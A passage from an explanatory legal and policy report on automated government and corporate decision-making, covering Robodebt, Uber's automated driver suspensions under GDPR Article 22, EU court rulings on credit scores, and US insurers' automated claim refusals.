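The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman, who had two contradictory opinions and decided not to question the scheme's legal authority. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and that its business rules, the written instructions behind the software, reflected the law. Comparing software with its business rules can show whether programmers followed them, but here one of the rules was wrong. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, then resumed it, and ministers cited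 the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Green's worry that human oversight helps officials defend bad systems applies to this inspection too.

Successful individual appeals did not stop the averaging either. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn benefit decisions, cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services disagreed with these rulings but did not refer them to Social Services for a possible appeal to the tribunal's higher level. It fixed the individual cases as directed and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

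In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft. Litigation in the Federal Court ended the scheme. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone and settled a second case, Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect as that advice.

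### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider empowering a new or existing body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Making the business rules available would probably have helped most with Robodebt, because averaging is simple arithmetic and a welfare lawyer could have spotted the conflict with the statute without seeing any code.

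Other recommendations addressed the specific failures through measures such as attaching legal advice to budget proposals, publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says those on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman are now in place.

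Australia does not yet have a general framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that it would develop a framework, as Pollock reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's drafting guidance, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), is a partial substitute. It states that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. If officials had followed such a rule in 2015, they would have had to ask parliament to authorise the automation, and someone might have asked how the calculation worked.

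Meanwhile, agencies have kept automating decisions. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that decided aged-care funding for most of a year, with no human override. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect". An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) criticised automated assessments that even a tribunal can review but not override, because it can only order a new assessment by the same system.

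Some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients were also due to resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to apply the law properly, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026).

Chaney, an independent, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require human oversight and override for high-risk government decisions and create a right to a fast review. The bill was still before parliament that month, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site.

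Carney concludes that, after the reforms, individuals again have adequate ways to correct errors in their own cases, but that Australia has neglected measures against harm across a whole system. The tribunal's experience with Robodebt suggests this gap is serious.

In a 2024 privacy law, parliament enacted a disclosure rule that starts on 10 December 2026, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the rule applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related"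 to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It covers decisions made after the start date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty can cover ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision. An organisation therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result. But a privacy policy is a general statement and does not explain the decision made about a particular person. A Robodebt recipient reading such a policy could have learned that a program used tax data to help decide debts, but probably not that it divided a year's pay by 26. The duty also gives nobody a right to have a person reconsider the result.

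The disclosure duty's effect will depend largely on enforcement. The Royal Commission listed the privacy regulator among the bodies that failed to hinder Robodebt. The regulator has since gained stronger powers. A week before the duty's start date, it announced that it had used them to issue its first infringement and compliance notices (OAIC, 2026).

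## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

EU law goes further than Australia's new disclosure rule. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted decisions made by software alone. Uber has been in two long disputes over that article because it cut drivers off from its app when its software suspected fraud or when passengers rated them poorly. Some drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Others complained to a regulator, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000.

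### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22, which Green quotes, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending a driver's contract has a legal effect. Blocking the driver's account for a few days may not, but the lost income can make the effect significant enough for the article to apply. The Dutch regulator treats this right as a prohibition, so a firm can break the rule even if nobody objects to the decision.

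There are three exceptions. A firm may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles of the GDPR require the firm to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences.

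Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a firm cannot escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber judgments, that human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled, in a case about credit, on the separate question of whether a score can itself be the decision.

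Many jurisdictions outside the EU have proposed or passed similar restrictions. Of the 19 such policies Green surveyed, 12 include a right to human intervention.

### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to data about drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The Reuters journalist Toby Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that those suspected included drivers who seemed to have taken needless detours to inflate the fare, or to have accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Other software tracked the ratings passengers gave.

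The court cases and the fine concern different decisions. The drivers who sued had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber said that its risk team in Krakow, Poland, had reviewed each case first. The judges had to decide whether that review was real. The regulator fined Uber over decisions in which it found no human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, these were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

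One driver could face both kinds of decision. The software might block an account within moments of a fraud alert, and the Krakow team might then close it permanently. Even if the team did its job properly, that would not make the automatic block lawful, and a human review a week later cannot restore the income the driver lost that week.

### The Amsterdam judgments

Four drivers brought the main case with support from the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Uber had told each driver that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. In three of the four messages, it gave no details of the alleged fraud.

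In its 2021 defence, Uber said that a specialised team investigated each alert using internal protocols and its own experience, and closed an account only if two employees agreed. The law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement in March 2021. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' organisations objected that they now had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand information about it. This was difficult because the best evidence of what happened in Krakow was in Uber's own files.

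The same court was stricter with Ola, a rival company, in a case about decisions that included wage penalties. It found that one of Ola's decisions was fully automated and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

In April 2021 the court also ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling is weak evidence about Uber's review process. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that Uber said it had not known about the case and that the court had given a default judgment in its absence. If so, no judge had heard Uber's account of how it reviewed those drivers.

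On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the main ruling for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had failed to show that the Krakow staff's review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the drivers' legal advisers works. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated and broke Article 22.

### What evidence was missing

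Uber told the judges that its protocols required staff to consider facts beyond the software's alert. But it did not explain how staff had influenced the outcome in these three cases, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber also did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber gave neither examples nor numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

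The fourth driver lost because Uber said its staff had held a personal interview before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court therefore found actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The two outcomes suggest that talking to the driver matters a great deal. A driver accused of taking a needless detour may know that the police had closed the road, which the software's data may not show. Two employees who look only at the same data are likely to miss the same facts, even if they work carefully and can overrule the software.

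An interview is still imperfect evidence, because the interviewer might lack the power to change the result or might already have decided. Figures on how many alerts the team rejected would help, but a very low rejection rate could mean either that the team approved alerts without properly checking them or that the software was very accurate. An inspector could tell which by re-examining a sample of closed accounts from scratch. The drivers had no power to do this, so the appeal court expected Uber to supply evidence of its own review.

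The Dutch regulator has since taken a similar position. In draft guidance from March 2025, it argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Colorado and California have tried to define real human review in their own rules.

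### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Uber also refused to explain how its software had detected the alleged fraud. It argued that the information was a trade secret, that competitors could exploit it, and that fraudsters could use it to evade the checks. The last point is reasonable, because a driver who knew what length of detour triggers an alert could stay just below it.

The appeal court rejected Uber and Ola's refusal because it was total. Dutch law allows a firm to withhold information to protect the rights of others, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Metikoš reports that the court thought the companies could protect their secrets by giving a partial explanation. They had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. A driver might then learn that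 detours counted for more than cancelled trips, without learning the threshold for either. Telling drivers which of their trips raised suspicion would probably help them more, because they could check those trips against their own records.

The court limited the right to this kind of explanation to solely automated decisions, which works against drivers. A firm that adds a real human reviewer avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain the software, even if the software still influences the result. Metikoš criticises this reading because people need an explanation in such cases too, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The criticism seems right, since someone who has to persuade a human reviewer that an alert is mistaken needs to know what caused it.

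On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation they had won the right to, and that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, the penalties represent 146 days of non-compliance. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the factors or logic the software used. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected this and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model.

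After the appeal judgment, an Uber spokesperson said that the court had failed to recognise the company's "meaningful human review", and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts Uber had closed between 2018 and 2020.

### The regulator's fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed the complaint that led to the fine. It complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of a group of drivers that grew to 171. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and worked on it with the CNIL.

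The Dutch authority dated its decision 17 August 2026 and published it four days later. According to its summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, it concluded that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. The authority added that Uber had since stopped both the unlawful decisions and the failure to inform drivers.

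Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Under Article 22, a firm that relies on an exception to automate a decision must let people dispute the result, among other safeguards. But offering that chance does not make an automated decision lawful if no exception applies.

Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. There is good reason to act quickly, since a driver who is cheating passengers could otherwise continue until someone reviews the case. The harm done by an automatic suspension then depends on how soon a person reviews it. Uber gave Reuters no figures on how long that takes, and "usually brief" could mean an hour or a week.

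The regulator found that software sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber told another outlet that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. This implies that it once did, but the phrase comes from a journalist's paraphrase and may not be Uber's own wording. The appeal may settle the disagreement.

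Uber's other main argument is that the fine is disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, who are probably the larger group. The regulator has not published a total either, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm.

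The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion; the legal maximum is 4%. That is a little less than a week's turnover. The Amsterdam court imposed a penalty of €4,000 a day for withholding an explanation, an amount Uber took in about every three seconds in 2025. The judge thought the daily penalty could be a sufficient incentive to comply, but judging by these amounts, only the regulator seems able to threaten a penalty that a company of Uber's size would notice.

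### Eight years from the first suspensions

The regulator acted much more slowly than the software. It issued the fine about six years after the complaint, eight years after the conduct began and four years after it ended. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over information for drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over transfers of their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both and has appealed against the new one. It may well pay less in the end. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or faced a legal challenge.

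A fine also does not directly compensate a driver who lost income in 2018. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

The inspection was slow partly because it was thorough. The regulator could examine how Uber handled suspensions across Europe, while the four drivers in Amsterdam could argue only about their own cases and, at first, could not successfully challenge Uber's description of its procedure. But an individual driver needs a remedy within days, and neither route provided one. Many people would also not know to ask for human intervention. In a survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to it.

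### Decisions too frequent to review

A person could review account closures fairly easily, because each driver can lose an account only occasionally. Pay and ride offers are harder to review. In 2023 the appeal court also ordered Uber to explain how it used automated decisions to set fares and share out work. The court reasoned that pricing affects drivers considerably because the system applies to every trip, so many small decisions together determine what they earn.

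The foundation WIE International has brought a Dutch class action against Uber for drivers in seven countries, including the UK. It argues in its court summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement, and that no exception applies. The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate from the economic consultancy Oxera, which found that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures.

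No company could have an employee approve every ride offer before it reaches a driver's phone. If Article 22 covers these decisions, Uber would need an exception, most likely the one for contracts, and would then have to let drivers challenge their pay with a person who could change it. Reviewing a month's earnings might help a driver more than reviewing a single fare, since a small bias shows up only over many trips.

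### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed giving firms more freedom to automate decisions as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which a firm may decide by software alone. It would also state that a firm may do so even if a person could have made the decision. At present a driver can argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because an employee could have made the decision. The change would greatly weaken that argument.

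PPC Land comments that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That is plausible for the temporary fraud suspensions, where Uber could argue that its contracts with drivers depend on stopping fraud at once. The argument is weaker for persistently low ratings, which build up over many trips and leave plenty of time for a person to review the file. The finding that Uber had not given drivers enough information is based on a different article of the GDPR.

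The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws, removed the change from its draft in early 2026. The change could still become law, because the Council and the European Parliament must agree on a final text. It was still a proposal when the regulator published the Uber fine that August.

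## Credit scores before the EU's Court of Justice

Uber both ran the software that flagged its drivers and closed their accounts, so the drivers knew whom to sue. In consumer credit, two companies usually share that work. A credit agency calculates a score that predicts whether someone will pay, and a bank or phone company uses the score to refuse the customer. If the customer asks why, the bank can point to the agency's score, and the agency can answer that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled in December 2023 on when a score itself counts as a decision, and in February 2025 on what the agency must then explain.

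### When a score is a decision

In July 2018 a person called OQ in court papers applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

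OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase some that was allegedly incorrect. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in 2020. OQ then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, covered the score.

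Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score, so the CJEU had to settle whether a score was a decision and whether its effects were serious enough. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. On the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

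Had the court ruled otherwise, nobody might have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had decided nothing. The bank had made a decision, but banks generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU wanted to close this gap in protection, so it placed the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

Oddly, the solution means that whether the agency has made a decision depends on what another company does afterwards. If SCHUFA calculated the same score for two people and only one person's bank followed it, Article 22 would cover only that person, and SCHUFA might not know which bank had followed the score.

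Article 22 also prohibits the scoring itself unless an exception applies, so the agency's obligations go beyond explaining its scores. noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group, published a decision by the Austrian data protection authority about a refused energy contract. The authority banned the credit agency from scoring the complainant without consent for use in automated decisions and ordered a full explanation within four weeks. It declined to ban the energy supplier's own automated decision.

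### How strong the reliance must be

The CJEU set no percentage for how much weight a score must carry to count as a decision. Its ruling uses the phrase "draws strongly", while its reasoning describes a score that plays "a determining role". As Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, the conclusion that the score was a decision rests on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about banks. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, noted that the judgment leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove that it has.

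A bank can truthfully call the score one factor among many and still refuse nearly everyone who scores badly. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The bank refuses 194 of the 200 with low scores, and 300 of the other 800 because of their income or debts. Low scores then account for at most 194 of the 494 refusals, or 39%, even though the bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. The CJEU relied on a finding about how often a low score leads to refusal.

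Even 97% would not be conclusive, because people with low scores may also have low incomes. The most informative cases are applicants with low scores but good incomes and few debts. If the bank refuses them too, the score is probably decisive. Unlike a refused applicant, an authority could find those cases in the bank's records.

German courts disagreed about how much a claimant must prove. In April 2025 a regional court, LG Munich II (2025), found no automated decision and therefore no duty to explain the algorithm. It also accepted the trade secret objection. Later that month another regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), presumed that companies that pay for scores rely on them, unless the credit agency shows otherwise. It held that a person can learn which data affected the score and how much weight each carried. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party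 Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg had also inferred strong reliance from the commercial use of scores and from banks' letters. The Bamberg court said the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. But in July the Munich appeal court required claimants to identify a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

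OQ's case returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025. TeamBank argued that it also considered income and existing debts, but the judges still found that it relied strongly enough on the score. The bank requested the score for every application, and SCHUFA had built a special version for this loan product using the bank's record of defaults. The finding seems right, since a bank has little reason to use a custom score and then give it little weight.

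Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question on 21 October 2026, when it set aside four Dresden judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas (*SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026), the test is whether the company deciding on the contract relied decisively on the score. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything further for now, but Hesse (*SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026) reports that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof. Consumers need that help because the lender holds the evidence of its reliance on the score, much as Uber held the evidence about its reviewers.

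Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also had to consider whether the right to an explanation applies only once a concrete decision has been made. The case involved a ruling against a credit agency, which the court annulled in June 2026. If the right does depend on a decision, a person who wants to check their score before applying for a mortgage may have to wait until a bank has refused them.

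### What the agency must explain

CK, the claimant in the second case, wanted a phone contract in Austria that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances inadequate (CJEU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand the score. The agency supplied nothing more, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied. CK sued again. The information the agency had sent CK showed a very good credit rating, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that CK could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

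The Vienna court hearing this second case appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

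The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. The purpose is to let people contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. "Equal weighting" is concise, but CK cannot learn from it which facts counted or why they led to a refusal. The agency must enable the person to understand which of their data the system used, however complicated the system is.

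The CJEU suggested that one acceptable method could be to say how far different data would have changed the result. A hypothetical explanation from an agency might read: "Your score was 480 and the operator requires 500. You lost most points because your oldest bank account is eight months old. If it were three years old, you would have scored 530." CK could reply that an older account is missing from the file. The formula alone would not make that error obvious, although an expert working for CK could learn much more from it.

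This method lets the agency choose which change to describe, so it could mention the bank account and leave out that CK's neighbourhood lowered the score by almost as many points. The Wiesbaden court's ruling in OQ's case is stricter. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must rank the factors from most to least influential and explain why each type of data helps predict repayment. It must also say whether neighbourhood data played a part and why 85.96% meant high risk. It may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret.

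The recipient of such an explanation cannot verify that it is true. The expert's list of other scores would have helped, because CK could have looked for people with similar data but different scores. But the list would also have revealed other people's data and perhaps the agency's method.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Under the CJEU's procedure, an agency that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court rather than simply refuse. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should learn something. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this, because a legislature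 cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

Full disclosure would give CK the formula and let CK pay an expert to examine it, but a competitor could get the same access by applying for a phone contract. Blanket secrecy would leave the agency to judge its own claim of secrecy. The CJEU's procedure guarantees that someone outside the company sees the material and can check whether it is really secret and whether the explanation matches what the software did. The second check may be more useful, given the contradictory results in CK's case. However, CK has to trust a judgment about evidence that CK may not be able to see or answer.

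This is demanding for judges and regulators, who must understand the material and keep it confidential. The Vienna court needed an expert even to establish what a sufficient answer would be. The GDPR already binds regulators' staff to professional secrecy and entitles regulators to all the information they need from a company. But the law cannot guarantee that officials will be sceptical. Hesse's commissioner accepted SCHUFA's secrecy argument in 2020, and Vienna's city council accepted an answer that a court had already found inadequate.

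Individual weighing would also be slow if many people asked for it. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day. Because one formula produces many scores, an authority that has examined it once should be able to reuse much of that work, as long as it still considers each person's circumstances. OQ complained in October 2018 and won in November 2025, and even then the court left the Hesse commissioner to choose how to make SCHUFA comply.

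### Gaming, copying and cost

Credit agencies have argued that people would manipulate a published formula and that rivals would copy it. Explaining individual scores also costs money. SCHUFA has since published its scoring method, which allows at least a partial test of these objections.

Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that the new score appeared in March 2026 and that people can calculate it themselves. According to SCHUFA, it runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA's six older industry scores drew on more than 250 criteria, over 100 of them sometimes hard to explain, according to slides by the law professor Blasek (2025). SCHUFA dates its move towards transparency to 2022, before the first CJEU judgment, so the court's rulings cannot fully explain the change.

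BASIC thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) reported that SCHUFA's official reason for keeping the formula secret was to prevent manipulation. There is now some evidence that people respond to the published criteria. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), reviewed complaints from people who said they felt forced to consider their score before changing providers or signing contracts. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common this is.

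The scoring rule harms someone who keeps an expensive bank account to protect a score, but it may not harm the lender. The lender loses only if people who earn points this way default more often than others with the same score. Borrowers who have taken out loans since March have had little time to default, so nobody can yet know whether this is happening.

A German ruling protected SCHUFA's formula in 2014, but the risk of copying now looks like a weaker reason for secrecy, at least in its case. SCHUFA holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people, and a rival could easily copy the twelve criteria without getting any of those records. The Wiesbaden judges found no plausible reason for continued secrecy once SCHUFA had announced its transparent score in April 2025. A small agency with ordinary data and an unusually good model would have more to lose from disclosure.

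Explaining a sum of twelve numbers should be cheap, but replacing the old scores probably is not. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026) reports that SCHUFA's operating profit fell by 11.2% in 2025, excluding a one-off gain, but this is little evidence of what transparency costs, because the new score had not yet launched. Lenders have to change their systems too, and banks generally need their supervisor's approval. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of its score customers have switched, and the company expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, a person can look up a good score under the new method and still get a refusal based on an old one, which resembles what happened to CK.

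Publishing the scoring method also does not give people a review of their scores. One person in the vzbv report had more than €300,000 in available money, no debts and a score of 695. Another asked SCHUFA to check a score and was told only that it was correct and could not be changed. People can now see which criterion lowered their score, but that does not help them argue that the criterion gives the wrong result in their case.

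### Germany's new scoring law

A German law that took effect on 20 November 2026 adds a right to such a review. People can contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a human decide. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that the previous law could authorise scoring under Article 22, because it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) contains the new provision, § 37a of the data protection act, which covers both.

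Whoever calculates the score must disclose, on request, the data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential ones, what the score means and who received it. As worded, this duty does not depend on how strongly a lender relied on the score. If courts read it that way, people in Germany will no longer have to prove that a bank relied strongly on their score before they can find out how an agency calculated it.

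The law also bans certain inputs, including age, gender, names, addresses and payments into and out of bank accounts. Bitkom (2026), which represents digital companies, had objected that fraudsters use some addresses, such as large housing complexes, unusually often. It wanted to keep the old rule, which banned only scores based entirely on address data. The fraud argument has some force, and a narrow exemption for fraud checks would have answered it, but the ban on address data has no such exemption. Bitkom also warned that removing relevant data can make predictions worse, but gave no figures.

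Bitkom also argued that the right to an explanation from the 2025 judgment already protects people sufficiently. But an explanation helps only those who ask for one, usually after a refusal. A ban on address data would also protect people who never learn that their address lowered their score.

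## Health insurers' automated refusals of care

When a US health insurer refuses care, a doctor signs the refusal, but software may already have determined the outcome. EU law raises a similar question about credit scores, where whether a score counts as a decision depends on how strongly the lender relies on it. Among insurers' systems, Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict have drawn the most attention. PxDx grouped claims for doctors to reject in bulk. UnitedHealth used nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth, to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital.

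### Cigna's bulk refusals

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks bills for treatment patients have already had. It compares the test or procedure with the diagnosis and flags the claim if the two are not an accepted match. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reviewed internal Cigna records from 2022 and found that over two months, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused about 60,000 in a single month. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

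At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over the same two months. Each refusal needed a doctor's signature, but the review was almost entirely nominal.

The records show how Cigna refused the claims, but not how many refusals were wrong. A mismatch may be a billing error, and the software could have been right about most of the mismatches. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding, and that a check after treatment cannot deny anyone care. The check can still leave the patient with the bill. Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Because that allegation is about the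 process, it could succeed even if the software was accurate.

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

nH Predict is used for older patients who move from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Their insurance is Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare (the US public health insurance for older people) that private insurers run for the government. The software estimates how long the patient will need to stay. UnitedHealth's staff decide when to stop paying, and the patient then gets a formal notice that coverage is ending. Both medical directors and care coordinators, who deal with patients and nursing homes, take part in those decisions.

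In a class action named after the estate of Gene Lokken, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's prediction in place of a doctor's judgement. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company calls it a care-support tool that considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities, and says it shares the results with caregivers to help plan recovery.

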